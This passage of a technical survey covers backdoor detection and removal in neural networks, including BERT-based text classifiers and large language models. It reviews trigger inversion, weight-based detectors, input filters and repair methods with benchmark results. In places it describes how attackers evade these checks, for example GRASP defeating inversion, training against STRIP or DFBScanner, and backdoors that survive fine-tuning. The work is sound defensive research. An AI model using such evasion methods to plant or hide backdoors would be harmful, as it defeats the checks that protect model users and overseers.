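One remedy is to search each pair of source and target classes separately. Wang and colleagues detected one such backdoor in a digit-recognition network this way. But a network with N classes requires N(N − 1) searches instead of N. They suggested that a divide-and-conquer search could reduce the extra computation to a factor of log N, but left its evaluation to future work.

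### Clean images

The search also needs clean images to which it can add candidate triggers. Wang and colleagues mostly used the training set, which a buyer of the network may never see, but their detection method still separated all six backdoored networks from the clean ones when it used only half of the test images.

Some later methods avoid the need for clean images by starting from random noise, but they are much less reliable. Yu and colleagues tested four such methods that use gradient-based searches. Three of them, DF-TND, FreeEagle and MM-BD, detected between 22% and 39% of the backdoored models while flagging 10% to 21% of the clean ones. The fourth, BARBIE, detected 88% but also flagged 59% of the clean models, so its alarms are nearly useless.

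### Words instead of pixels

Neural Cleanse doesn't transfer directly to text. A classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative has only two classes, and their mask norms are always equally far from the median. Each class therefore has an anomaly index of 1 / 1.4826 ≈ 0.67, and the test can never flag either one.

The search itself is also harder, because words can't change gradually. One common language model, BERT, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens (words or pieces of words), which allows about 28 trillion sequences of three. PICCOLO, by a team led from Purdue University, makes the choice continuous. Reese and colleagues describe how it works:

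1. Represent each word of the unknown trigger by a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary.
2. Replace the step that splits text into tokens with matrix multiplications that give the same result for ordinary words and also accept mixtures of words.
3. Insert the unknown words into clean sentences and follow the gradient toward probabilities that change the model's answers.
4. Take the most probable words and measure how strongly the classifier's decision depends on the presence of each one.

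Because of the fourth step, PICCOLO doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. If the search finds only two words of a five-word trigger, those two may not change the model's answer alone, but the model may still be unusually sensitive to them. PICCOLO treats that sensitivity as the sign of a backdoor. On 3,839 models from three TrojAI rounds and models with two newer attacks, it had a ROC-AUC of about 0.9. It ranked first in Rounds 6 and 7.

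A related method from the same group, DBS, is designed to end with actual tokens. A mixture that is 10% each of ten words may fool the model, but no attacker can type it. DBS controls how mixed the result is with a temperature, which divides the tokens' scores before the softmax function turns them into weights. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 1. At 0.1, the first token gets more than 99.99%. Starting at a low temperature tends to trap the search on a poor choice, so DBS lowers the temperature gradually. On 1,584 TrojAI models and 120 models with stealthier attacks, DBS was more accurate than four alternatives, with its largest lead over each ranging from 12 to 43 percentage points.

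### Why a clean model can fail the test

The anomaly index measures how unusual a class is compared with the others, so a high score doesn't by itself show that the class is dangerous. In the ten-class example, if the last class had a norm of 89 instead of 20, it would score 2.1 and fail the test, although its patch would be only 11% smaller than the median one. A class can differ by that much without a backdoor, for example because it resembles the others more closely.

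Testing more classes also makes false alarms more likely. If the norms in a clean network followed a normal distribution, each class would have a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below the median. About one in five clean ten-class networks would then be wrongly flagged, and a clean network with 1,283 classes would have about 29 false alarms. Wang and colleagues found 23 wrongly flagged classes in their backdoored YouTube network. But no class in the clean version exceeded the threshold, so the normal distribution is only a rough guide. They regard the 23 as useful warnings, since those classes were easier to attack than the rest.

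Natural backdoors are harder to dismiss, because the search may return a small pattern that really works. *EX-RAY* tries to recognize them by comparing neurons. Given two classes, such as stop signs and speed-limit signs, it finds the smallest set of neurons for which swapping activations between images of the two classes also swaps the network's answers. These neurons represent the natural difference between the classes. EX-RAY then repeats the comparison between plain stop signs and stop signs with the reconstructed trigger. If the two sets overlap strongly, it treats the trigger as an imitation of a speed-limit sign's natural features and clears the model.

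According to Reese and colleagues, EX-RAY improved the accuracy of ABS by 17–41% and that of Neural Cleanse by 25%. But it would also classify a backdoored model as clean if the attacker had chosen a natural feature of the target class as the trigger.

The success rate of the reconstructed pattern does not always distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one either. In object detectors, which locate and label several objects in one picture, adversarial patches on clean models can succeed more than 50% of the time. When a planted trigger works only in its exact form, the search often recovers an imperfect version that succeeds only 50–70% of the time. ODSCAN, an inversion method for object detectors, therefore also checks the detector's confidence in each box it draws around an object.

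### The cost of many classes

Reconstructing a trigger on the YouTube network took an average of 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 classes on one graphics processor. At that speed, a network with 1,000 classes would take about four hours, but searching all 999,000 pairs of source and target classes would take 169 days. Larger networks take longer per class. Wang and colleagues estimated up to 17 days for the Trojan Attack networks, equivalent to six and a half days for 1,000 classes, even without searching each source class separately.

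They saved time by stopping some searches early. After about ten steps, the 100 classes with the smallest masks stayed mostly the same, so they completed the search only for those 100 and for another 100 chosen at random to estimate the normal spread of mask sizes. This took 1.3 hours instead of 5.2 and still found the target class.

Stopping early can miss the true target class if its mask shrinks slowly at first. In one TrojAI model, the target class had a larger mask than many other classes until the fifth round of optimization. K-Arm, another method from the Purdue group, works on one class at a time and favors those whose masks are small or shrinking quickly. It chooses partly at random, so it can return to a class it passed over earlier. Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm reduced scanning time by 62–99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS, with slightly better accuracy.

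The search space for reconstructing a trigger is even larger in object detectors, because the trigger may affect any of the many boxes. Existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model in TrojAI's Round 10, where the limit was ten minutes. ODSCAN drops unpromising boxes and pairs of classes as it searches, and finishes in a few hundred seconds.

Running a gradient-based search for longer does not help if the gradient does not lead to the trigger. A team at Indiana University found that ordinary backdoors usually still work when the trigger is changed slightly, so a search that gets close can follow the gradient to the trigger. The team then designed GRASP, an addition to existing attacks that changes how the model responds to patterns close to the trigger. The backdoor remained effective, and gradient-based inversion no longer detected it.

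## Detecting a backdoor from the model's weights

An attacker who blocks the gradient search for a trigger still has to store the backdoor, usually in the model's weights. Weight analysis looks for it there without running the model, so the defender doesn't need images or a guess about the trigger's shape. However, most of these methods need a collection of similar models that the defender knows to be clean or backdoored.

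### How poisoning marks the weights

The mark is easiest to explain in the final layer. For each class t, the network multiplies the latent representation r by a row of weights w_t and adds a constant b_t, the bias. The result is the class's score, which the network converts into a probability p_t. A training step of size η on an example labeled t changes the row as follows:

w_t ← w_t + η(1 − p_t) r

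If the example has some other label, the step subtracts η p_t r instead. Training on a correctly labeled stop sign therefore moves the speed-limit row away from the picture's representation, but if the attacker adds a sticker and relabels the picture as a speed limit, training moves the row toward it. In most common architectures the entries of r are never negative, so moving toward r raises the row's weights. The target class's row ends up with an unusually large sum because it has to produce high scores for pictures of every class that might carry the sticker.

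Reese and colleagues describe a detector from the University of California San Diego that looks for a class whose weights have an unusually large sum. It adds up each class's row of weights and applies Dixon's Q test, which divides the gap between the largest and second-largest sums by the full range of sums. If nine classes have sums that range from 1.0 to 1.5 and the tenth has a sum of 3.0, Q is 1.5/2.0 = 0.75. Ten evenly spaced sums would give a Q of 0.11.

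In the tests where Yu and colleagues reran Neural Cleanse, this detector caught 64% of the backdoored models and flagged 11% of the clean ones. Their explanation starts from what the backdoor has to achieve. If the trigger shifts the latent representation by δ, the target class t beats another class j when

(w_t − w_j)·r + (w_t − w_j)·δ + (b_t − b_j) > 0

When j is the image's true class, the first term is normally negative, so the other two have to outweigh it. Training can do this by enlarging the weights in row t, by turning the row toward δ without enlarging it, or by raising the bias. Summing a row's weights may detect only the first of these changes.

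Simple measures of the whole network do no better. Huster, Lin and colleagues tested the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024). On image classifiers from TrojAI's Round 11, the average norm was no better than guessing, even though backdoored models might be expected to have larger norms because they must react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier that received the norm of each weight tensor (one layer's array of weights) separately was right 64% of the time, so the weights did contain some sign of the backdoor, but not the expected overall increase in norm.

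### A linear detector from start to finish

Huster and colleagues therefore let a classifier find the mark. They treat every weight as one coordinate of a point and ask whether a flat boundary can separate clean models from backdoored ones. The defender proceeds as follows:

1. Collect clean and backdoored reference models with the same architecture as the suspect.
2. If all of them started from one pretrained model, subtract its weights, so that only the changes remain. Scale each tensor by its standard deviation.
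3. If the models started from random weights, sort the entries of each tensor by size.
4. Train a small classifier on each tensor alone and keep the 25 tensors that best separate held-out reference models.
5. Within those tensors, compute the ROC-AUC of each weight as if it were a detector by itself. Keep the 1,000 weights whose values are furthest from 0.5 in either direction.
6. Fit a logistic regression, which learns a coefficient for each of the 1,000 weights. It turns their weighted sum s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), that the model has a backdoor.
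7. Process the suspect's weights in the same way and compute its probability. A sum of 2, for example, gives 88%.

Other detectors use summary statistics of the weights instead of the raw values. A TrojAI team from the research institute ICSI computed each tensor's minimum, maximum, mean, norms and rank, along with its singular values, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. The team then trained standard classifiers, such as random forests, on these features.

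### Why the order of neurons matters

A network with two hidden neurons that computes 5·max(0, 2x) + 4·max(0, −x) has first-layer weights (2, −1) and second-layer weights (5, 4). Swapping the neurons changes the weights to (−1, 2) and (4, 5) but leaves the function the same. A detector that compares the first weight of each model would find a difference between 2 and −1, even though the models compute the same function. Training from random weights is equally likely to produce either order, and an attacker can shuffle the neurons on purpose.

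After sorting, both versions have the weights (−1, 2) and (4, 5). The entry at a given position in a sorted tensor is a quantile, such as the value that 99% of the weights fall below, so it means the same thing in every model. Sorting loses information about which neurons each weight connects. The table shows how sorting affects ROC-AUC. The networks in the first four rows come from a 2022 competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge, and started from random weights. The last three rows use Round 11 models, which started from pretrained weights.

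| Models | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, road signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNet, Round 11 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| ResNet, Round 11 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformer, Round 11 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Models fine-tuned from the same model probably keep their neurons in roughly the same order, so sorting the neurons discards useful information. This may hurt detection less than the last rows suggest, since the sorted detector still scored 0.99 on the Round 11 leaderboard.

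SRI's team built the symmetry into the detector. Suppose a function of N weights must give the same answer in any order. If it contains no terms beyond squares and products of pairs, it has to take the form

f(x) = a + b Σxᵢ + (c₀ − c₁) Σxᵢ² + c₁ (Σxᵢ)²

This operation has four adjustable numbers for any N, while an unrestricted function of the same kind has N² + N + 1, or 10,101 for 100 weights. The team stacked operations of this type into deep networks that read weight matrices. On Round 12's malware classifiers, a version that read the raw weights scored 0.80, while one that read only histograms of weights and eigenvalues scored 0.67. Reading raw weights often took too much memory, since the intermediate results for ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights did not fit in 24 GB.

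### Results in the TrojAI rounds

The table gives ROC-AUC for the unsorted linear detector, ICSI's weight statistics and the best competing method that Huster and colleagues found on the leaderboard. A dash means they or Reese and colleagues give no figure.

| Round | Models | Linear detector | ICSI | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detectors | 0.96 | – | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classifiers | 0.99 | – | 0.96 |
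| 12 | Malware classifiers | – | 0.99 | – |
| 13 | Object detectors | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 17 | Malware classifiers | – | 0.99 | – |
| 18 | Malware classifiers | – | 0.72 | – |

These are impressive results for a method that never runs the model. Huster and colleagues used the same procedure in every round, while most competitors tailored theirs to each one. ICSI's detector processed all of Round 12's models in about ten minutes, but Round 13 took 34 hours because the team computed eigenvalues for many tensors.

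A high ROC-AUC doesn't guarantee usable probabilities. Cross-entropy scores the probabilities by averaging −ln of the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer, so a detector that always outputs 50% scores 0.69. In Round 16 the linear detector ranked the models well, with an ROC-AUC of 0.89, but its cross-entropy was also 0.69 because it sometimes gave a high probability to the wrong answer.

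In Round 13, the test models came from a different distribution than the training models and had different triggers. The linear detector did little better than guessing, and the only method to score above 0.8 used a form of trigger inversion. But detectors can sometimes work on unfamiliar triggers. Huster and colleagues trained the sorted detector on small classifiers of clothing images with one trigger and tested it on classifiers with another, and it scored between 0.83 and 1.00.

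### Too few reference models, too many weights

Huster and colleagues generally needed about 50 reference models per architecture, partly because with fewer models, some weights separate backdoored models from clean ones by chance. With 11 backdoored and 12 clean models, a weight unrelated to backdoors has a 2 in 1,352,078 probability of separating the two groups perfectly (1,352,078 is the number of ways to choose 11 models from 23). A model with 100 million weights would therefore have about 150 such weights, all useless for classifying the next model. With 25 models of each kind, the expected number is almost zero.

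Round 9 provided only about 23 training models for each combination of task and architecture, and many of the linear detectors did poorly. When Huster and colleagues added the released test models, roughly quadrupling the number of training models, every detector scored at least 0.6 and the average was 0.77.

ICSI's accuracy was also lower on larger models when the dataset and trigger were held fixed. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large model's spare capacity lets many tiny weight changes add up to a backdoor, while a small model needs bigger changes that are easier to detect. They caution that larger models produce more features, which calls for more reference models, and that different architectures are hard to compare. Huster and colleagues saw a similar pattern on Round 9's question-answering models and propose that developers avoid models much larger than the task requires.

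Yu and colleagues' results complicate this explanation. Their final-layer detector caught 96–100% of backdoors in four of six CIFAR-10 architectures but only 66% in the shallowest one, where they think the backdoor's mark was spread over several layers. Spare capacity may help an attacker, but detection also depends on how the architecture distributes the backdoor.

### Detectors that ask questions

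A meta-classifier is a classifier whose inputs are other models. The linear detector is one, but the best-known kind classifies a model by its outputs. In MNTD, by Xu and colleagues, the defender trains many clean and backdoored "shadow" models, sends the same few inputs to each, and gives each model's combined outputs to a small classifier. Training adjusts the inputs along with the classifier, so that clean and backdoored models produce different outputs on them. Reordering a model's neurons doesn't change its outputs, so no sorting is needed.

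Zhang, Bai and colleagues (*BARBIE*, 2025) trained MNTD on 512 clean and 512 backdoored shadow models. Against patch triggers on CIFAR-10, MNTD flagged 41% of backdoored models and 59% of clean ones. The two rates add up to about 100% in nearly all their tests, as they would if the threshold flagged half of an evenly mixed set. Such a threshold could explain many of the false alarms, but not why MNTD sometimes flagged clean models more often than backdoored ones.

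### The Trojan Detection Challenge

In *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) describe a competition they ran at the NeurIPS 2022 machine-learning conference. Detectors already did well on standard backdoors, but theoretical work suggested that an attacker could make backdoors much harder to find. The organizers therefore trained their backdoored networks to resemble clean ones and to ignore patterns close to the real trigger. The main track had 3,000 networks, half of them backdoored, across four image datasets, and entrants received a third of the networks labeled as clean or backdoored.

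| Task | Measure | Best entry | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the backdoor | ROC-AUC | 0.9998 | 0.737 |
| Name the target class | Accuracy | 98.6% | 55.7% |
| Locate the trigger patch | Overlap with the true patch | 28.4% | 6.6% |
| Detect networks built to evade detectors | ROC-AUC | 1.00 | 0.603 |

MNTD and ABS scored below Neural Cleanse on detection. The winning team, Exness, trained simple models on simple statistics of each layer's weights, which worked well on the MNIST and CIFAR networks. Entrants had difficulty finding the patch even when they knew a network was backdoored.

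In a separate track, entrants acted as attackers and trained 200 MNIST networks whose backdoors had to work more than 97% of the time. The organizers tested these networks with MNTD and two simpler detectors. The best of the three had scored 0.941 on ordinary backdoored networks, but it scored only 0.493 on the winning entry. The metric was flawed because a defender can reverse the output of a detector that scores far below 0.5 and get useful predictions. Even so, the top entries reduced MNTD to chance, although the organizers had trained it on the submitted networks.

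For the final round, the organizers used one of the top evasion methods to build 1,000 new networks. Neural Cleanse scored 0.603 on them, and MNTD and ABS performed at chance. Two teams reached 1.00, one of them with a deep network that took the weights directly as input. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that an attacker who evades existing detectors has little assurance of evading new ones. However, the defenders moved last, so the competition didn't test whether attackers could then evade the winning detectors.

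### BARBIE

BARBIE needs only clean reference models. It runs the later half of the network on artificial latent representations, so it falls between weight analysis and trigger inversion. Its central measure compares how strongly two representations control the answer. Let v_b and v_k be representations that the network assigns to classes b and k. The relative competition score is the smallest β for which the network assigns the mixture

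(1 − β)v_b + βv_k

to class k. A high score means that v_b is hard to overrule. In a network with an ordinary patch backdoor, triggered images had an average score of 0.65, compared with about 0.5 for the same class in a clean network. Triggers that varied from image to image gave 0.17, so BARBIE treats unusually low scores as suspicious too.

The defender has no triggered images, so BARBIE uses gradient search to construct two representations for each class. One makes the class as likely as possible, and the other also suppresses every other class, which should make any trace of a trigger more visible. BARBIE then computes the scores for all pairs of classes and flags the model if they fall outside the range found in clean models.

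In Zhang and colleagues' tests on more than 10,000 models, BARBIE detected at least 91% of backdoors that work on every source class and at least 84% of those that work on only one. It flagged at most 3.65% of clean models. It also detected nearly all models with the Adaptive-Patch and Adaptive-Blend backdoors, which had defeated the data filters. But these tests used only one architecture per dataset. BARBIE raised many false alarms in a broader retest by Yu and colleagues, who suspect that their clean models, trained from different random starting points, varied more than its boundaries allowed.

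### A scan in one millisecond

Yu and colleagues' own detector, DFBScanner, also uses the final layer, but it computes up to 62 indicators per class instead of a single row sum. These include the mean, spread and norm of the class's weights, its bias, and how much its row differs in direction from the others. DFBScanner averages the indicators into one score per class, then uses cosine similarity to compare the list of scores with the average list from clean models. Cosine similarity is 1 when the two lists are proportional. If four classes normally score 0.3 each and a suspect model's classes score 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3, the similarity is 0.87. If that is below the threshold, DFBScanner flags the model and names the third class as the target.

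With indicators chosen separately for each architecture and dataset, it detected 97.17% of the 1,200 backdoored models in the same retest and flagged 0.95% of the 210 clean ones. It took about a millisecond per model on an ordinary processor. On the larger set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, the detection rate was the same but the false positive rate rose to 4.19%, a figure the paper's abstract leaves out. The attacks that poisoned training data used a 10% poison rate, and a lower rate might leave a weaker trace in the weights.

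Tuning the detector required another 160 clean and 864 backdoored models. Yu and colleagues also tested the detector without these models, on batches of mostly clean models, by looking for the models least similar to the rest. With three backdoored models in each batch, it found 51 of the 54 backdoored models and raised no false alarms. Because this approach compares models with each other, a model-sharing site with many versions of the same network could use it, but a buyer with one model could not.

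In the last test, the attacker knew about DFBScanner and kept the final layer looking ordinary. The stricter of two such attacks reduced the detection rate to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on road signs, but it also lowered the attack success rate by 8 to 9 points and clean accuracy by 2 to 3 points. Yu and colleagues suggest countering such attacks by inspecting earlier layers, which would make the scan slower.

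## Rejecting triggered inputs and removing backdoors

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor can still try to stop any backdoor from working. While the model is in use, the defender can check each input and reject any that seem to contain a trigger. The defender can also alter the model so that a trigger would lose its effect.

### STRIP

An ordinary patch trigger works on almost any picture, and Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, used this against the attacker. If a defender blends a clean picture of an 8 with a picture of a 5, the network may answer 8, 5 or something else, usually without much confidence. If the 8 carries a trigger, the network tends to return the target class with high confidence whatever the defender blends in. STRIP checks each input as follows:

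1. Make N copies of the input and blend each one with a different clean image.
2. Run the network on every copy and compute the entropy of its output, H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of class i.
3. Average the N entropies.
4. Reject the input if the average is below a threshold.

Entropy is 0 when the network is certain and log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 when it gives ten classes equal probabilities. If the network assigns probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25% to three classes for one blended copy of a clean image, the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5. If a trigger pushes the probabilities to 99% for the target class and 1% for another, the entropy is 0.08.

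The defender can set the threshold using clean inputs alone. Gao and colleagues treat the entropies of clean inputs as normally distributed and choose what share of them to reject. In one CIFAR-10 test, the mean entropy was 0.97 and the standard deviation was 0.30. About 1% of clean inputs should therefore fall below 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 ≈ 0.27, which is close to the threshold of 0.28 used in the test.

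The formula measures how confident the network is on each copy, not whether its answers agree. If a network gave a different answer to every copy of a clean input but was certain each time, the average entropy would be 0 and STRIP would reject the input. This seems rare, since blending made the tested networks unsure about most clean images.

Gao and colleagues tested five combinations of dataset and trigger, most of them with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered inputs. With the threshold set to reject 1% of clean inputs, STRIP caught every triggered input in four of the five. In the fifth, where the trigger was a small square on handwritten digits, it missed 1.85%. The average miss rate at this setting was below 1%, but they write that the rate was always below 1%. They had to reject 3% of the clean digits to get the miss rate for the square below 1%.

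Even with a 1% false alarm rate, STRIP would reject about 100 clean road signs for each triggered one if one sign in 10,000 carried a trigger. Ten copies of each input were enough on road signs, and STRIP's check also took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for the prediction itself. Running the copies in parallel would reduce the delay.

STRIP works in two cases where Neural Cleanse's outlier test fails. It separated clean from triggered inputs perfectly when the trigger was a faint cartoon covering the whole image. When a network had ten triggers, one for each class, STRIP missed at most 0.1% of the triggered inputs for any class while rejecting 0.5% of the clean ones.

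### Triggers that escape STRIP

STRIP assumes that the trigger still works after blending. A trigger that works only on certain source classes may stop working, because blending also weakens the features of the source class. Gao and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 network whose trigger had an ASR of 98.2% on seven source classes, but only 19.7% on ships and 12.4% on trucks. The entropies of clean and triggered inputs still differed somewhat, but a defender would need examples of triggered inputs to set the threshold. Gao and colleagues concluded that STRIP is not effective against such triggers. Sample-specific triggers may cause a similar problem, since a pattern computed for one image can stop working when the defender changes that image.

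An attacker who knows about STRIP can also train the network to make uncertain predictions on blended triggered images. Gao and colleagues blended triggered images with clean ones, gave the results random labels and added them to the training data. The backdoor still had an ASR of 99.95%, and clean and triggered inputs had similar entropies. But the entropy of clean inputs rose above 3.0, close to the maximum for ten classes, so a defender who checked clean inputs would notice something wrong. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) avoided this problem by training the network to match the entropies of triggered inputs to those of clean ones, so no threshold could separate them.

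SentiNet, a filter by Chou and colleagues, finds the region of an image that most influences the network's answer, then pastes it onto other images. If the pasted region makes the network misclassify most of them with high confidence, SentiNet rejects the original input. Gao and colleagues cite error rates of about 6% for both missed triggers and false alarms, and note that SentiNet works less well on large triggers. When Abad and colleagues tested a later filter, Scale-Up, with its default settings, the attack success rate averaged 62% on CIFAR-100 at a 1% poison rate.

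### Learning the filter from backdoored models

PSMA, which SRI's team developed for TrojAI, replaces the fixed rule with a second network. This network compares the suspect model's activations on an input with its activations on a set of clean reference images, then accepts or rejects the input. SRI trained it on 288 road-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, using up to 20 clean and 20 triggered images for each. Reordering the suspect model's neurons or the reference images doesn't change PSMA's output, so it needs fewer training models.

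Since PSMA doesn't require the network's answer to stay the same after blending, it could in principle recognize triggers that STRIP misses. But all the classifiers in its tests had patch triggers, so the results don't show whether it would detect warps or sample-specific patterns. PSMA made the right decision for 81% of inputs with one reference image, 87% with ten and 90% with 300.

Another version of PSMA corrects the activations instead of rejecting the input, so the model can still give a useful answer. The correction is less reliable with poor reference images. Reese and colleagues report an ASR after correction of 17.8% with 300 suitable images and 25.7% when five of the 300 contained triggers. With images from a different domain, the ASR was 29.0% and clean accuracy fell from about 97% to 90–91%.

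### Fine-tuning and pruning

A filter leaves the backdoor in the model, so it has to run for as long as the model is in use. Repair is meant to remove the backdoor permanently. The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on clean examples, in the hope that it stops responding to the trigger.

However, fine-tuning on clean examples may leave the backdoor almost unchanged. In many networks, a neuron outputs zero whenever its total input is negative, and the gradient is then also zero for the weights leading into and out of that neuron. If a neuron responds only to the trigger, clean images therefore produce no gradient to change those weights.

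In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) first delete neurons that respond to the trigger but are mostly inactive on clean images. To find them, they run the network on clean images, record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and delete neurons one by one, starting with the least active. The first neurons deleted usually respond to neither clean nor triggered images. The next ones respond to the trigger, so deleting them lowers the attack success rate (ASR) while clean accuracy stays about the same. Eventually the defender starts to delete neurons that the ordinary task needs, and stops when clean accuracy has dropped by more than 4%.

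This reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for face recognition, from 77% to 13% for spoken-digit recognition, and from 98% to 35% for road-sign recognition. The rate fell sharply only after Liu and colleagues had deleted 68–82% of the neurons in the layer. A real defender who doesn't know the trigger can't see that drop, so they have to use the loss of clean accuracy to decide when to stop.

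An attacker can evade pruning by training the same neurons to handle both the trigger and the ordinary task. Liu and colleagues built such an attack and defended against it by fine-tuning the network after pruning. Fine-tuning complements pruning because it can change the neurons that are active on clean images, which this attack also uses for the trigger. In the best case, the combination reduced the attack success rate to 0% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4%.

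### Neural Attention Distillation

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation* (NAD), repair a backdoored network using a copy of it. They first fine-tune the copy, the "teacher", on clean images. They then train the original network, the "student", to classify the same images correctly while focusing on the same parts of them as the teacher.

To measure this focus, they take the activations at each position in a layer, square them and add them up across the layer's channels. If a position has activations of 3 and 1 in two channels, its value is 10. The resulting map A shows where the layer responds most strongly. For each clean image, the student minimizes

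L(F_S(x), y) + β Σₗ ‖ A_T/‖A_T‖₂ − A_S/‖A_S‖₂ ‖₂

where T and S stand for teacher and student, the sum runs over several layers l, and β sets how closely the student must match the teacher. Dividing each map by its length means that only the pattern of attention matters, not its overall strength.

Li and colleagues compared NAD with three other repair methods on six attacks, five on CIFAR-10 and one on German road signs. Every method used 5% of the clean training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. Mode connectivity repair is an earlier method that is meant to remove the backdoor's paths through the network.

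| Repair | Average ASR | ASR of the most persistent attack | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 100% | 83.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 37.4% | 75.1% | 80.6% |
| Fine-Pruning | 67.0% | 99.7% | 80.5% |
| Mode connectivity repair | 25.6% | 64.3% | 79.8% |
| NAD | 7.2% | 19.6% | 80.8% |

Fine-Pruning did worse than fine-tuning alone. Li and colleagues suspect that the last convolutional layer of their network had too few neurons to separate the backdoor from the ordinary task. All four methods lowered clean accuracy by about three or four points.

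NAD's advantage is probably somewhat overstated, because Li and colleagues chose a different β for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do. *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also criticizes NAD for leaving a non-negligible ASR and lowering accuracy. Its method has the student match the relations between the teacher's attention maps in different layers. In the best cases, the method's reported ASR is 94.85% lower than NAD's and its accuracy is 3.23% higher.

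### Unlearning

Fine-tuning and NAD never show the network a trigger. Adversarial unlearning instead searches for a pattern that acts like one and trains the network to ignore it. I-BAU, the method in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2021), can be written as

min over Θ of max over δ of Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ + δ; Θ), yᵢ)

where the size of δ is limited. The formula resembles the one for adversarial training, but the same δ applies to every image, because a trigger has to work on many images. As the weights change, so does the most harmful δ, and I-BAU takes this into account when it computes each training step. It needed as few as 100 clean examples, and it was the only defense in its paper's comparison that worked across all eleven attacks. With one trigger and one target class, the repair took an average of 7.35 seconds.

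Selective Amnesia, from a TrojAI team at Peraton and Indiana University, removes a backdoor without searching for its trigger. The defender first trains the network on clean examples with random labels, so that it forgets both the ordinary task and the backdoor, then retrains it on a small set of correctly labeled examples. These restore the ordinary task but contain no trigger, so they shouldn't restore the backdoor. The method depends on the first stage erasing the backdoor while leaving enough of what the network has learned for a small dataset to repair the rest. Reese and colleagues rate its results on images and text above those of earlier defenses, but don't report how much accuracy the network loses.

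### TrojAI's Fidelity scores

A repair that removes the backdoor can also ruin the model. TrojAI therefore combined both effects in one score, called Fidelity:

Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / (ASR before) × (accuracy after) / (accuracy before)

Suppose a repair reduces the ASR from 95% to 19% and clean accuracy from 90% to 81%. It removes 80% of the attack's success and keeps 90% of the accuracy, so its Fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A repair that removes 90% of the attack's success and keeps 80% of the accuracy gets the same score, although a user might strongly prefer one to the other. For clean models, TrojAI sets the first factor to 1, so the score depends only on how much accuracy remains.

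Reese and colleagues compared PSMA with simple weight pruning on image classifiers. PSMA does not change the weights, but it still counted as mitigation because the program included filters in that category.

| Method | ASR afterward | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
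| PSMA, correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

(The last score is 0.94 elsewhere in their report.) These are strong results for PSMA, but SRI trained it on other backdoored road-sign classifiers, and a defender facing an unfamiliar kind of model wouldn't have similar examples to train on.

The results on large language models were much worse. TrojAI replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The table shows four leaderboard entries.

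| Entry | ASR afterward | MMLU score | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Fidelity | 66.3% | 0.578 | 0.52 |
| Second-highest Fidelity | 58.6% | 0.523 | 0.51 |
| "trojai-example" | 76.1% | 0.591 | 0.45 |
| Lowest ASR | 40.5% | 0.251 | 0.30 |

The winning score of 0.52 may be only about 0.09 above what a program would have scored by returning every model unchanged. The winning entry's average MMLU score was 0.5794 on backdoored models, 0.5761 on clean ones and 0.5780 on all of them, which implies that about 43% of the models were clean. If the leaderboard averaged Fidelity over all models, such a program would have scored 1 on the clean ones and 0 on the rest, or about 0.43 overall. The entry with the lowest ASR still left the backdoor working 40.5% of the time, and it reduced the MMLU score to what a model would get by guessing among four answers.

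Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is unsolved. The repairs they studied can reduce the threat, but a defender can't be certain that no backdoor remains. One reason is that researchers measure the remaining attack success rate with a trigger they planted themselves, while a real defender has no trigger to test. Poisoning can also create several working triggers, so a repair that disables the planted one may leave others. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks that edit the weights layer by layer to plant a backdoor that can survive later fine-tuning. Safety training has also failed to remove some backdoors from language models.

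### Repairing every model

A cautious buyer could skip detection and repair every model before using it. This avoids relying on a detector that might miss a backdoor, and theorists have proved that a defender can remove some backdoors that they cannot detect. Gao and colleagues object that repairing every model is cumbersome when most are benign.

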